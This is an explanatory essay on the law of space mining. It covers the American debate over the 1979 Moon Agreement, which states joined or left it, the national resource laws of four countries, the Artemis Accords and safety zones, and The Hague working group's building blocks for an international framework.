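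Owen answered that the limiting words in Article 11 had been written to prevent this. The Soviet Union had insisted on them as a condition of accepting the phrase, so one of his colleagues told Multinational Monitor that it was odd to hear critics call the treaty a Soviet plot. Owen also expected the politics to differ from those of the seabed negotiations. Countries with copper or nickel mines had fought for limits on seabed production because they feared competition, whereas NASA's experts thought that lunar material would be useful mainly in space and would not compete with mines on Earth. If the conference did produce a bad regime, the United States could refuse to join it. Any new treaty would need the Senate's approval, and American companies could go on mining outside it.

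The critics doubted that refusal would be so easy. Ratiner thought that the United States had almost never withdrawn from a multilateral treaty because it had come to dislike it. Supporters said that not signing in 1980 would be embarrassing, and he asked why walking out years later, with an organisation already running, would be less so. Owen's side had a fair answer to this too, which was that other countries might write a worse regime if the United States stayed away.

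Owen was right about the law. Ratiner better understood what the negotiation would be like for those involved, since a government that accepts a slogan like "common heritage" must then spend years arguing about what it means. But he was too sure that its meaning was already fixed. The 1994 revision of the seabed rules kept the phrase and removed much of what he objected to.

### Rules for an industry that did not exist

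Frosch, whose agency knew most about the subject, felt less strongly about the treaty than the other witnesses did. He thought it neither helped nor prevented much, and described his view as "massive indifference". He disliked making law for activities that nobody had experience of, because the real situation would probably differ from the one the lawyers had imagined. Governments could not tell whether they were giving away their interests, since they did not yet know what those were.

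He also acknowledged the opposing argument that perhaps governments can agree on sensible rules only before any of them has an advantage to protect. But he was concerned that they seemed to have started "before anybody understands what they are talking about".

NASA's estimates support his view that the treaty came early. Frosch expected the first two stages of technical development to take about seven years each. A demonstration of readiness might follow between 2000 and 2010, at a cost at least comparable to that of the Apollo programme, with commercial operation later. Stevenson, the subcommittee's chairman, observed that neither the United States nor, as far as he knew, any other country had plans to exploit the Moon. The only reason Art Morrissey of the White House science office could give for a treaty was that a framework would be ready when the technology was.

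Schmitt attacked the administration for having no policy on space resources, arguing that without one it could not know what to ask for. Jerry Grey of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics said that American technological strength would decide the terms of any future regime and that the wording of the treaty mattered much less. On that view, the Agreement could offer little to a leading space power, and the United States had no reason to commit itself early.

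The State Department replied, as the Agreement's supporters still do, that the detailed rules would come only when exploitation was close. Owen estimated that exploitation was 15 to 30 years away. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the details until later, but it does not explain why the parties had to choose the most contentious words at the start.

### Three proposals to save the treaty

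The mildest proposal, from the international law section of the American Bar Association, was for the United States to ratify the agreement and attach statements explaining how it understood common heritage, ownership and the absence of a moratorium. A Senate staff member had warned the L5 Society that the international court in The Hague would ignore such statements. Owen disagreed, arguing that a declaration becomes part of a country's treaty relations with the other parties if they do not contest it within a reasonable time. But an objection from a large group of developing countries would have reopened the whole dispute.

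Ratiner wanted common heritage to be defined first. He proposed that the United States return to COPUOS before any country had ratified the treaty and explain that the Senate was unlikely to approve the existing text. It should then offer to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement attached to the treaty, defining common heritage as free access for all. Under this definition, anyone able to mine a site could do so, first come, first served, subject to rules on safety, the environment and respect for others' claims.

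Stevenson asked Ratiner whether he really expected other countries to agree. Ratiner said he did not, at least in the foreseeable future. If he was right, their refusal would prove that the State Department had misread the phrase, and if he was wrong, the Senate would have a good treaty. He admitted that the best outcome for business would be to "kill this treaty dead". The protocol was partly a trap for the treaty's supporters, but it was still a fair test, because it asked them to get in writing what they said everyone had already accepted.

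Eilene Galloway, a space-law expert who had written a study of the treaty for the Senate, looked for a model outside the law of the sea. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), a summary supplied by Ratiner's office, reports that she thought the future conference could create something like INMARSAT, a new international organisation that provided satellite communications to ships and in which a country's influence grew with its financial stake. She suggested that the United States set up an advisory committee at once to start working towards it.

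Ratiner replied in his own testimony that developing countries had accepted unequal votes in the older satellite organisations because they wanted satellite communications and needed the industrialised countries to build them. He said they had no such need for lunar metals, which might one day compete with their exports, and had far more influence at the UN than when those organisations began. He may have been right about the politics of 1980, but Galloway's idea addressed the fear behind most of the American objections, that a majority of states without rockets would control the states that had them. Mark Hopkins, an officer of the L5 Society, later suggested much the same compromise, with votes in proportion to investment.

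### How the American debate ended

The hearings did not lead to a decision. Owen said the government would probably not decide before the following year, and in November 1980 Carter lost the presidential election to Ronald Reagan. L5 News' *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982), a reprint of a 1981 magazine report, quotes officials who called the treaty a "dead issue". Reagan did not plan to send it to the Senate. According to a State Department lawyer, the agencies reviewing it never submitted their report.

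The L5 Society claimed the credit and deserves a good part of it. Without its campaign, Carter might well have signed in early 1980, when his officials still hoped to defend the text they had negotiated. To prevent that, the society only had to make the treaty troublesome enough for the administration to put off a decision. Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, then objected to the seabed treaty on similar grounds, and after that the Moon Agreement had little chance. Reagan's first Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had been president of United Technologies.

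The United States could stay out of the Moon Agreement by not signing it, and it did not formally reject the treaty until 2020, when it stated its objection in an executive order.

### The other spacefaring states

The Soviet Union had different reasons, since it had no private mining companies to protect and by 1979 had obtained the wording it wanted on common heritage. In 1980 a UN official told Multinational Monitor that the Soviet Union would sign as soon as the United States did, and that another 20 or 30 countries would follow. The duties to report on missions and admit visitors probably explain why it waited. Hosenball had told the Senate subcommittee that the United States would behave much as the treaty required even without it, whereas the Soviet Union would have to change its habits. If the Soviet Union had signed alone, it would have opened a secretive programme to other parties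 without receiving any new promise from its main rival.

China did not help draft the Moon Agreement and was only an observer at the COPUOS session that approved it. It joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1983 and the three treaties on rescue, liability and registration in 1988, but not the Moon Agreement. The most likely explanation is that China accepted the rules shared by the two established space powers and saw no advantage in a treaty that both had avoided. Japan made the same choices, joining the rescue, liability and registration treaties in 1983.

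Ratiner had predicted that Japan and Western Europe would wait for the United States. Japan, Britain and West Germany did. Britain and West Germany also declined to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, so they probably shared the American dislike of the seabed model. But some Western European states did not wait. Austria, whose diplomats had brokered the compromise, had signed before Ratiner spoke, the Netherlands signed six months later, and Belgium joined in 2004. None of these three had a national space programme that could mine the Moon.

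France signed early, on 29 January 1980, and added a declaration about the ban on the threat or use of force. Ratiner told the Senate subcommittee that French officials had taken the treaty directly to their most senior leaders for approval without consulting colleagues who knew the seabed talks. His account is second-hand and he opposed the treaty, but it would explain why France signed quickly and then lost interest. After the United States dropped the treaty, ratifying it would have bound France to duties that no other major space power had accepted.

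India signed on 18 January 1982, when the American debate was nearly over. Signing was consistent with its earlier position on behalf of developing countries, which was that mining should be banned until a regime existed. By not ratifying, India remained free to change its position, and this freedom became more useful as its own space programme grew. In 2023 it landed a spacecraft in the Moon's south polar region. A country that can reach the ice there itself has less reason than it had in 1973 to make everyone wait. This is an inference from India's changing interests, and the explanation for France is also an inference. A state that signs without ratifying is not bound by the treaty's detailed duties, but it should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it still intends to join.

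### The parties, and Saudi Arabia's departure

The UN depositary's record lists 17 parties to the Moon Agreement: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uruguay and Venezuela. Seven of them signed and then ratified it, and the other ten joined later without signing. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed but have not ratified.

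Eight of the Moon Agreement's present parties joined after 2000, most recently Armenia in 2018. Venezuela had indicated in 1980 that it would not sign unless the United States did, but it joined in 2016 even though the United States still had not signed. No party has sent people into space on its own rocket or landed a working spacecraft on the Moon.

Saudi Arabia is the only state that has left the Moon Agreement. It joined in 2012, gave notice on 5 January 2023 and ceased to be a party exactly a year later. The depositary's record includes no reason, but the most likely one is that Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022. The Accords are American-led principles for civil space exploration that allow the extraction of resources. Saudi Arabia may have wanted to make clear which approach it supported before taking part in lunar projects.

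Saudi Arabia could have stayed in the Moon Agreement after signing the Artemis Accords, as Australia and Mexico had. It seems to have judged that membership might create a legal complication and offered no benefit it would miss. Hosenball had reminded the subcommittee in 1980 that a party could withdraw, and Saudi Arabia's exit shows that a state can do so in practice, at least while no regime exists and no one has made arrangements that depend on that state's membership.

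### The clause, its timing or the lack of need

The common-heritage clause is the best explanation for the American refusal. Critics cited it constantly, and similar objections kept the United States out of the Law of the Sea Convention, even though that treaty offered it valuable navigation rights. Ratiner stressed in 1979 that the Moon Agreement offered no comparable benefit. The United States could at least accept a bad mining regime at sea in exchange for free passage for its ships and submarines, but it already had freedom of movement in space under the Outer Space Treaty.

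The clause explains much less about why other states stayed out. Argentina first proposed applying the principle to the Moon, and Brazil is credited with the wording that broke the deadlock, yet neither has signed the Agreement. Egypt, which supported Argentina's draft, and Nigeria, which helped to write another, have not joined either. These countries are very unlikely to have stayed out because they feared having to share. China, Japan, Russia, India, France, Germany and Britain all accepted the same phrase for the seabed when they joined the Law of the Sea Convention in the 1990s, after its mining rules had been revised.

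Hosenball recalled that countries without space programmes had seen Article 11 as the only part of the Moon Agreement that might benefit them directly. But the article promised them a share only in what the parties mined. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had stayed out, there was no prospect of the parties mining anything, so developing countries could expect no direct benefit from ratifying.

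The early timing made this worse. Frosch had heard that rules are easiest to agree on before anyone has a stake in them, and this proved true of the text, which every member of COPUOS approved. But the same lack of stakes made ratification harder. Owen acknowledged that the United States had seen "no urgent need" for the treaty in 1972 and had not changed its mind in seven years of talks. No American company was waiting for its protection, and no agency had a mission that depended on it. Supporters therefore could not point to anyone who would be worse off if the treaty failed, while critics could point to a loss, however distant, if it succeeded.

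## National mining laws, the Artemis Accords and the dispute over ownership

By 2015 some companies wanted legal protection for mining in space, and they sought it from Congress rather than the United Nations. Planetary Resources, an American firm that hoped to mine asteroids, lobbied hard for a law that would let it own what it extracted, and Congress passed one that November. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed with their own laws, and in 2020 the United States began collecting signatures for the Artemis Accords. These laws and the Accords rest on the view that the Outer Space Treaty already permits mining, so companies need not wait for a shared regime.

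### The case for doing without a shared regime

The United States has held this view for decades. In 1979 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the ban on appropriation covers natural resources only while they are "in place", and that states and companies may own what they have removed. In their book chapter *Space Mining*, the lawyer Michael Byers and the astronomer Aaron Boley test this reading clause by clause and find it "at least tenable".

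The rest of the argument relies on articles that every major spacefaring state has accepted. Mining ice to make fuel is a use of space, which Article I leaves free to all states. A national mining law can provide the supervision that Article VI requires, and governments can handle conflicts between projects through Article IX consultations. Supporters therefore see little need for a new treaty. They also see a drawback in waiting for one, since any member of COPUOS could delay it.

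The argument is stronger for ownership of extracted resources than for control of the mining site. A parliament can require its courts to treat a tonne of lunar ice as a company's property, which protects the company against theft at home, but it has no power over a foreign rover that drives into the same crater. National law still does not resolve the question Senator Schmitt raised in 1980 about a rival landing next door.

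### Four national laws

The *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* (2015) allows US citizens, including companies, to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" space resources they obtain in accordance with applicable law, including US international obligations. The Act defines a space resource as an "abiotic resource in situ in outer space" and includes water and minerals in the definition. It also directs the President to discourage government barriers to the space resources industry.

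Congress added a disclaimer that the United States was not asserting sovereignty, exclusive rights or jurisdiction over any celestial body, or ownership of one. The disclaimer is only a "sense of Congress", which creates no enforceable rule, but Congress clearly intended Americans to own the resources they took from a celestial body without anyone owning the body itself.

The Act makes mining subject to federal authorisation and supervision but does not create a licence for it. Congress instead asked the President to report within 180 days on the powers the government would need. As of April 2026, the relevant chapter of the U.S. Code, *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization*, still had the same three sections, unamended.

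Luxembourg's *Law of July 20th 2017* begins with the statement that "Space resources are capable of being owned." The Space Review article *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship* translates this as "capable of being appropriated", which is closer to the French but fits poorly with a treaty that bans appropriation. The government had to amend an earlier draft after a negative opinion from the Council of State, which advises on bills.

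Most of the Luxembourg law is about licensing. It gives the state powers over space companies that no international body has. A company must have its registered office and central administration in the country, disclose its main shareholders and show that it can cover the risks of the mission. It pays a fee of €5,000 to €500,000 and must use its authorisation within 36 months or lose it. Anyone who mines without authorisation faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €1.25 million. A court can also order an unlawful operation to stop, with a penalty of up to €1 million for each day it continues.

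Japan's *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities* (2021) is the most precise about when ownership begins. A company must submit a plan stating the purpose, place, duration and methods of its work. If the government licenses the plan, the company acquires what it mines "by possessing the space resources with the intention to own them", so it gains no title under the Act to anything still in the ground. To help prevent disputes, the government normally publishes the plan's main details, but it may withhold them if publication would unjustly harm the company.

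Japan's law also protects the interests of other states that exercise their freedom to explore and use space. It commits the government to work with others to harmonise systems internationally, while taking account of the competitiveness of Japanese industry.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) passed its first space law in 2019. Its current law, *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023*, requires a permit for extracting and using space resources and lets the Cabinet set the conditions. In November 2025 the Cabinet replaced its earlier conditions with *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations*. An authorised operator may own, sell, store and use what it extracts, but this does not affect the country's international obligations. Before authorising a mission, the UAE Space Agency must consider other countries' rights of access to stations on the Moon and the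 duty to consult about interference. The agency also keeps a database of where and for how long each operator will work, and may use it to determine priority rights "at the national level".

Suppose the United Arab Emirates and Japan each license a company to mine the same crater. The Emirati agency can decide priority only among its own operators. Japan's public notice might warn both companies in time, but neither country's law determines which company has priority.

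All four laws make companies' activities subject to the state's international obligations, so they cannot settle what those obligations are. If the Outer Space Treaty forbids owning extracted material, the American grant of ownership rights has no effect, because nobody could obtain the material lawfully. Brian Israel, who worked on the 2015 Act at the State Department, later described national legislatures as taking sides in "an unresolved interpretive debate".

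Byers and Boley worry that leaving mining to national laws will lead to a race to the bottom, with companies registering wherever the rules are weakest. Luxembourg offered subsidies to mining companies that incorporated there, but its licensing rules are, on paper, much more detailed than the American ones, so a small state can seek the business without having lax rules. The danger is greater if many more countries compete for the same companies.

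### The executive order of April 2020

In 2020 the American government began to recruit support abroad. In an executive order of 6 April, *Encouraging International Support for the Recovery and Use of Space Resources* (2020), President Donald Trump wrote that uncertainty about the right to recover and use resources had discouraged some companies from joining the American programme to return to the Moon. He said that questions about the Moon Agreement had deepened this uncertainty, and that only 17 of the 95 members of COPUOS had ratified it.

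Trump issued an order making it American policy to encourage international support for public and private use of space resources, "consistent with applicable law". He told the Secretary of State to seek joint statements and other arrangements with foreign governments, and to report on progress within 180 days. The first states signed the Artemis Accords 190 days after the order.

The order also requires the Secretary of State to object whenever another state or an international organisation treats the Moon Agreement as customary law. Such objections would prevent the custom from binding the United States if one ever formed. The Agreement had far too few parties for that to be close, so the instruction was mainly a precaution.

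In its best-known sentence, the order states that the United States does not view outer space as a "global commons". Goehring (2021), in *Why Isn't Outer Space a Global Commons?*, argues that the term has more than one legitimate meaning. As Su (2022) summarises the distinction in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, the term enables activity in military and geopolitical contexts but constrains it in economic ones. Trump was presumably rejecting the constraining sense, which implies that shared resources need shared limits. The American case for mining depends on the other sense, that space is open to everyone.

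### The Artemis Accords

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates were the eight governments that signed NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) on 13 October 2020. The Accords set out principles for the civil exploration and use of the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. A country must sign them to take part formally in Artemis, the American programme to return people to the Moon.

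In Section 10 of the Artemis Accords, the signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Because of the word "inherently", a government that signs accepts that mining need not breach the treaty but can still object to a particular mine, for example because it takes over a whole crater. The signatories also commit to informing the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their extraction. They intend to use their experience to help develop international rules, including in COPUOS, so signing does not commit a state to the view that national laws are enough.

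Section 11 introduces safety zones, areas around an operation where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid interference. A zone should cover the area where normal work or an accident could reasonably cause harmful interference. The responsible government should base the zone's size on accepted scientific and engineering principles, adjust it as the work changes, and end the zone when the work stops. It should notify the other signatories and the Secretary-General, and explain the basis for the zone to any signatory that asks. Other signatories commit to respecting reasonable zones and to coordinating before they operate inside one. All signatories also commit to free access to every area of celestial bodies.

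The Accords are a "political commitment" and create no new legal obligations, though they repeat some that the Outer Space Treaty already imposes. The signatories agreed that the text was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. They intend the principles to apply to their civil space agencies and, mainly through contracts, to companies acting on a government's behalf. A company that mines for its own customers could therefore fall outside the Accords unless its government wrote the same principles into the company's licence.

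By 28 October 2026, when Vietnam signed, 78 states had joined the Artemis Accords, including France, Germany, Brazil and Nigeria. Of the first five countries to land a working spacecraft on the Moon, the United States, India and Japan have signed, but China and Russia (as the successor to the Soviet Union) have not. In 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, said that Russia would not accept "any attempts to privatize the Moon", which he called illegal. In 2021 China and Russia agreed to plan their own lunar research station. Thailand, Senegal and Serbia take part in that project and have also signed the Accords.

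### Does taking the ice mean taking the Moon?

Defenders of mining start from the freedom of use in Article I and read Article II as a rule about territory. The treaty bars states from appropriating "outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies", which they take to cover places but not material removed from them, such as a tank of water. They compare mining to fishing on the high seas. No state may own any part of the high seas, but a crew owns the fish it catches there, since the freedom to fish would be worth little if the crew could not keep its catch.

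The same analogy supports ownership of extracted ice but not of the deposit. Su points out that nobody can own fish still in the high seas, because that would make everyone else's freedom to fish meaningless. A company that owned the ice still in a crater would shut out other users in the same way.

Opponents reply that Article II also bars appropriation "by means of use or occupation", so its drafters must have thought that use could amount to appropriation. Yannick Radi, a professor of international law, notes in *Space Mining in Practice* that the article does not make clear whether the ban covers only the surface or also the subsurface and the material a body consists of. Opponents argue that it covers all of these, because a ban on appropriating the Moon must also apply to every cubic metre of it.

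Opponents also think the ban on national appropriation applies when the owner is a company, because the company's title would come from a state's law. They can point to the 1966 negotiations, when a Belgian delegate observed that several delegations had understood the ban to cover private property titles as well as sovereignty, and that nobody seemed to have contradicted them.

The comparison with fishing is weak because fish reproduce and fishing leaves the sea in place, whereas mining removes part of the ground, which does not grow back. The deep seabed is a closer match. Reynolds, Verdon and colleagues explain in *Resource Extraction in Outer Space*, the record of a 2024 panel, that the seabed also fell under the freedom of the high seas until states negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention. That history supports both sides, because governments came to regard first come, first served as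 unfair for minerals but needed a new treaty to replace it.

In July 1966, during negotiations on the Outer Space Treaty, a French delegate asked whether "use" meant only activities like launching satellites or also exploitation, such as extracting minerals from the Moon. The Soviet delegate replied that no human activity on the Moon could justify national appropriation, but that it would be unwise to make rules for situations nobody could yet judge. Byers and Boley conclude that the treaty does not address who owns extracted resources and that the negotiators left the question for later.

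If Article II leaves open who owns extracted resources, the miners have the better case on that article, because international law does not normally presume restrictions on states. But a company would have only permission to keep what it extracts. It would not own the site, and its government would still have to respect the interests of other states.

### An asteroid mined until nothing is left

If extraction is never appropriation, a company could lawfully mine an asteroid ten metres across until nothing remained, provided it never claimed the asteroid itself. It would then own everything the asteroid had consisted of, even though nobody may appropriate a celestial body. Fishing does not raise this problem, because a fleet cannot end up owning the sea by catching fish.

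Opponents of resource ownership have difficulty explaining why sample missions are legal. If removing any part of a celestial body appropriates it, Japan broke the Outer Space Treaty with its Hayabusa mission, which returned dust from the asteroid Itokawa in 2010, yet governments do not treat such missions as breaches. Opponents could make an exception for science, which Article I protects, but a crew that drank water from lunar ice would still be using up part of the Moon. They could also object only to removal in commercial quantities, but Article II makes no such distinction.

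Another solution is to argue that a ten-metre rock is too small to be a celestial body. The treaty does not define the term, so this argument is possible, but someone would then have to decide how large a celestial body must be. The asteroid Bennu, which NASA has sampled, is about 500 metres wide.

A company might also take a whole asteroid. In 2023 NASA contracted the American firm TransAstra to build an inflatable device that could enclose an object in space. A company that bagged a small asteroid would control all of it before extracting anything. Vance's distinction between resources in place and resources removed would then be of little use, because towing the bag would remove the whole asteroid from its place. The American Act defines an asteroid resource as one found "on or within" an asteroid, which does not obviously include the asteroid itself. According to an article in The Space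 Review, the Act more broadly leaves it unclear whether Americans can own certain space resources.

These cases are easiest to resolve if Article II is read as forbidding exclusive control of a place but not the using up of material. Mining the asteroid until nothing is left would then be lawful under that article, and other states would have to rely on the duty of due regard to object. They would rarely have strong grounds, because there are so many small asteroids. They would have stronger grounds if a company used up all the ice in one of the few good polar craters. Enclosing an asteroid in a bag is harder to defend even on this reading, because the company would exclude everyone else from a whole celestial body, even if only temporarily.

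Other states may also have safety concerns. Byers and Boley warn that asteroid mining could create streams of debris, and that most physical contact with an asteroid changes its path. In some circumstances, such a change could create a new risk of an impact on Earth.

### Whether a safety zone is occupation

A safety zone may keep others off the ground it covers. Radi imagines two companies planning to mine the same area of the Moon. Company A announces its mission first, but company B lands first and has been working for a few months when A arrives. Under the Accords, B's government could have set up a safety zone. If A's government had signed them too, it would be expected to give notice and coordinate before A worked inside the zone. The Accords do not require A to stay out, and they do not provide for anyone to settle a disagreement between the two governments.

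Radi thinks that a reasonably temporary zone does not amount to a claim of sovereignty. It is less certain that such a zone is compatible with free access, because even a duty to coordinate before working in an area limits its use. The Hague working group's building blocks go further and would let a state restrict access for a limited period.

A small safety zone has a good basis in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires due regard and consultation. If a landing would blast a neighbour's solar panels with dust, asking the newcomer to coordinate applies that duty. Size and duration are the main difficulties. A zone may last as long as the operation, which could be decades for a mine. At sea, a safety zone around an oil platform may not normally extend more than 500 metres. The Accords set no maximum size, and the operator's own government decides what is reasonable, at least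 initially. On a narrow sunlit ridge near the lunar south pole, two or three large zones could cover all the useful ground. If the operators also turned others away for decades, their control would be hard to distinguish from occupation.

China and Russia have not committed to respecting these zones. If a Chinese rover approached an American mine, China would have to show due regard, and to consult if it expected harmful interference, but it could ignore the boundary the United States had drawn. It could also declare its own overlapping zone. Radi therefore doubts that safety zones offer much safety if important spacefaring states stay outside the arrangement.

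### Settling a treaty's meaning through practice

States can settle the meaning of an unclear treaty by the way they apply it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose rules on interpretation lawyers widely accept as customary law, requires interpreters to consider later practice "which establishes the agreement of the parties". This practice includes laws and official statements as well as physical acts. A protest by another party can prevent agreement from forming. Silence may count as acceptance if a state knew about the practice and had reason to respond.

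In 2020 NASA sought to set a precedent for a government buying extracted material from a private owner. It offered to buy small amounts of lunar soil once private companies had extracted it, and signed contracts with four of them. The companies did not have to bring the soil back to Earth.

There was little precedent before then. Sotheby's auctioned three Soviet Moon rocks for $442,500 in 1993 and for $855,000 in 2018. Byers and Boley give these sales little weight because nothing suggests that the Soviet or Russian government approved them. In 2012 Congress confirmed that former astronauts owned the equipment they had kept as souvenirs, but excluded lunar rocks.

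The Accords are better evidence, because each signature is an official statement about what Article II means. It matters little that they are non-binding, since the question is what states agree the treaty already means. When Byers and Boley argued that a handful of states could not establish the agreement of the parties, they were counting four national laws, whereas the Accords now have 78 signatories. But the Vienna rule requires more than a majority, and at least 40 of the 118 parties to the Outer Space Treaty have not signed. Some governments have also stated a different view. In 2021 Indonesia told COPUOS that both non-appropriation and the common heritage of mankind applied to space resources. The wording on extraction in the United Nations working group's draft principles is still in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed.

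The Accords have made it much harder to argue that all commercial extraction is illegal, but they have not settled the meaning of Article II. The signatories include Argentina, which first proposed the common-heritage principle for the Moon, and India, which once wanted mining to wait for an international regime. Su, who teaches at Wuhan University in China, sees a clear trend in state practice towards treating extraction as part of the freedom to use space. China has plans for lunar mining and may eventually find the American reading more useful than Rogozin's.

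Even full agreement on this point would leave many questions open, including how large a mine may be and what its operator owes to other countries. Byers and Boley fear that the practice of the United States and its companies will settle these questions and become customary law that binds most other states. They want governments to negotiate a multilateral treaty first.

### States that have accepted both

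Twelve of the 17 parties to the Moon Agreement have also signed the Accords: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye and Uruguay. They do not seem to have jointly explained how the two relate, but the texts are fairly easy to reconcile. Only the Agreement is a treaty, so a party must follow it if the two conflict. Under Section 2 of the Accords, joint activities should also respect each signatory's legal obligations. For these twelve states, those obligations include the Moon Agreement, although the Accords' preamble lists the other four UN space treaties but not this one.

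The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords hardly conflict on ownership. The Agreement bars property in resources "in place", and the Accords state only that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Seven states defended the Agreement in 2008 as compatible with commercial sales, and all except Pakistan have since signed the Accords.

These states have less freedom in other respects. If Australia set up a safety zone, the Moon Agreement would still limit the area its station could occupy and require it to admit visitors from other parties. The Agreement also requires Australia to help establish an international regime that shares benefits equitably, whereas the Accords provide for sharing scientific information but not mining proceeds.

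A government can meet both commitments by cooperating with NASA while it works for a regime in COPUOS. Belgium has partly done this. In 2019 it told the Legal Subcommittee that the duty to create a regime might already have begun, and in 2024 it signed the Accords. Holding both commitments would be harder to defend if companies from these states started selling lunar ice before their governments had asked for a conference on the regime. The twelve states could call that conference on their own.

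## The Hague working group's building blocks

In November 2019 a working group based in the Netherlands proposed twenty "building blocks", short recommendations for a future international framework on space resources. They include a proposal that operators register a site internationally and obtain a priority right to it. This would give a way to decide which company goes first if two governments license companies to mine the same crater. Neither their national laws nor the Artemis Accords settle that question. The group had no authority to create the framework, and it left open whether the result should be a treaty, a set of non-binding principles or something else.

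### An informal group with government backing

*The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group* (Masson-Zwaan, Lefeber and colleagues, 2017) traces the group to a roundtable in The Hague on 1 December 2014, where diplomats, scientists, lawyers and business leaders discussed the lack of rules for mining asteroids and other bodies. The group started work in 2016 with support from the Dutch government, and Luxembourg's government also helped pay for it. Leiden University's Institute of Air and Space Law led the consortium that hosted it. By 2018 the other partners were universities in Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Luxembourg, a Japanese legal institute and two American foundations.

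About 30 members from governments, companies, universities and other organisations made the working group's decisions. René Lefeber of the Dutch foreign ministry chaired it. *The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group* (Masson-Zwaan, Lefeber and colleagues, 2018) reported 26 members at the time and more than fifty observers, who could speak at meetings only if the chair invited them.

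The group first met in Leiden in April 2016, and in September 2017 it circulated a draft of nineteen blocks. It then invited comments from anyone interested and set up one expert panel on technical questions and another on social and economic ones. The group adopted the final text by consensus on 12 November 2019, at its last meeting, in Luxembourg, according to *Adoption of the Building Blocks for the Development of an International Framework*, a notice in the journal *Air and Space Law*. Four of the people involved edited a book-length commentary, published the following spring.

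In the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Building blocks of a future space economy*, a set of interviews from November 2019, some participants explained why they had not left the work to COPUOS. Giuseppe Reibaldi, the group's executive secretary, called UN discussions cumbersome and said, "Industry cannot wait that long." He wanted governments to pass the blocks as national legislation, which would give companies from different countries a common basis for consulting each other and resolving conflicts. Mathias Link, of the agency, saw the group as a step between national laws and the UN. Its members could talk openly because the meetings were informal, and diplomats could use the results later.

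Reibaldi's plan could hinder Link's. Governments that had written the building blocks into their own laws would feel less pressure to negotiate an international agreement, but only an agreement, or at least a common practice, could make every country respect the same registry.

Companies were apparently not the main obstacle. Mahulena Hofmann, a law professor at the University of Luxembourg who took part, said that operators were keen to work under rules and did not oppose obligations. A company that plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a mine has good reason to want its neighbours to follow the same rules.

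### How the twenty blocks fit together

Luxembourg and the Netherlands' *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2024) contains the full text of the building blocks. Most of them include the phrase "The international framework should" because the group was advising the governments that would negotiate the framework, not the companies that would mine space resources.

The first four blocks cover the framework's objective, key terms, scope and principles. The objective is to create an "enabling environment" for space resource activities that takes all interests into account and benefits all countries. The framework would apply throughout the solar system to minerals, to volatile materials such as water and, in a few locations, to sunlight. It would cover searching for resources, recovering them and extracting raw materials, but not the later use or sale of those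 materials.

Under the rest of the text, operators gain recognised rights to a site (Block 7) and to what they extract from it (Block 8). In return, their governments accept responsibility for them (Block 5), give due regard to other countries (Block 9), prevent and repair harm (Blocks 10 to 12), share benefits (Block 13) and publish information (Block 14). Block 6 gives each government jurisdiction over things its operators make in space for use in mining, such as a landing pad of lunar soil. Blocks 15 to 17 apply existing treaty rules on rescue, liability and visits, and the last three cover institutions, disputes and review.

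### Mining ice in a polar crater

If states turned the building blocks into a binding framework, a company that wanted to mine ice on a crater floor near the Moon's south pole would first need its home government to authorise the project and review whether the company could carry it out safely.

The company then registers its site. Under Block 7 it could obtain a priority right to search for ice, to recover it, or both, "for a maximum period of time and a maximum area", and other countries would recognise that right. Radi reports that the group justified this right in its commentary on the grounds that a company that has paid to find and develop a deposit should have the chance to earn its money back, and that competing companies should not get in each other's way. Senator Schmitt had found no such protection in the Moon Agreement.

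It is unclear who would grant the right. Under Block 7, operators obtain it "upon registration in an international registry", which suggests that whoever runs the registry would decide. But under Block 14, states register their operators' rights, and Block 18 gives an international body the task of governing the registry but not of awarding sites. Perhaps the home government would award the right and the registry would only record it. In that case, two governments could award the same ice to two companies. The obvious solution would be to give priority to the earlier entry, but the blocks contain no such rule.

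The blocks also leave open how large an area the right covers and how long it lasts. Both should depend on "the specific circumstances" of the project, but the group proposed no figure, formula or decision-maker. Sundahl (2019), in *An International Registry and Registrar for Priority Rights to Extract Resources*, expects areas to be smaller where many operators want the same scarce lunar ice. An asteroid that seldom comes near the Earth might justify a right lasting a hundred years. Unlike Luxembourg's law, the blocks set no deadline for starting work, so a company might register the best part of a crater just to keep its rivals out.

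Sundahl, an American law professor, has worked out how the registry might operate. The company would look up the crater on a public online map and see who was already working there. If its project was certain to interfere with theirs, it would choose another site. If the two projects might coexist, it would consult the existing operator and adjust its plans before applying. The registry would then notify the neighbours, who could object, and any objection would lead to more talks. If the talks failed, the company could withdraw its application or go ahead and risk having to pay for damage. Sundahl also mentions a stricter version, in which a registrar would accept or reject the application.

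He borrowed this procedure largely from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency through which countries coordinate radio frequencies and satellite orbits. He believes it could work without a new priority right, because the Outer Space Treaty already requires due regard for a registered neighbour. That is plausible for dust and collisions, but the procedure would not protect the company's ice. Existing liability rules cover injury and damage to property, and the company does not own ice still in the ground, so a rival could dig it out from next door without damaging the company's property. To keep the deposit, the company would need the explicit right in Block 7.

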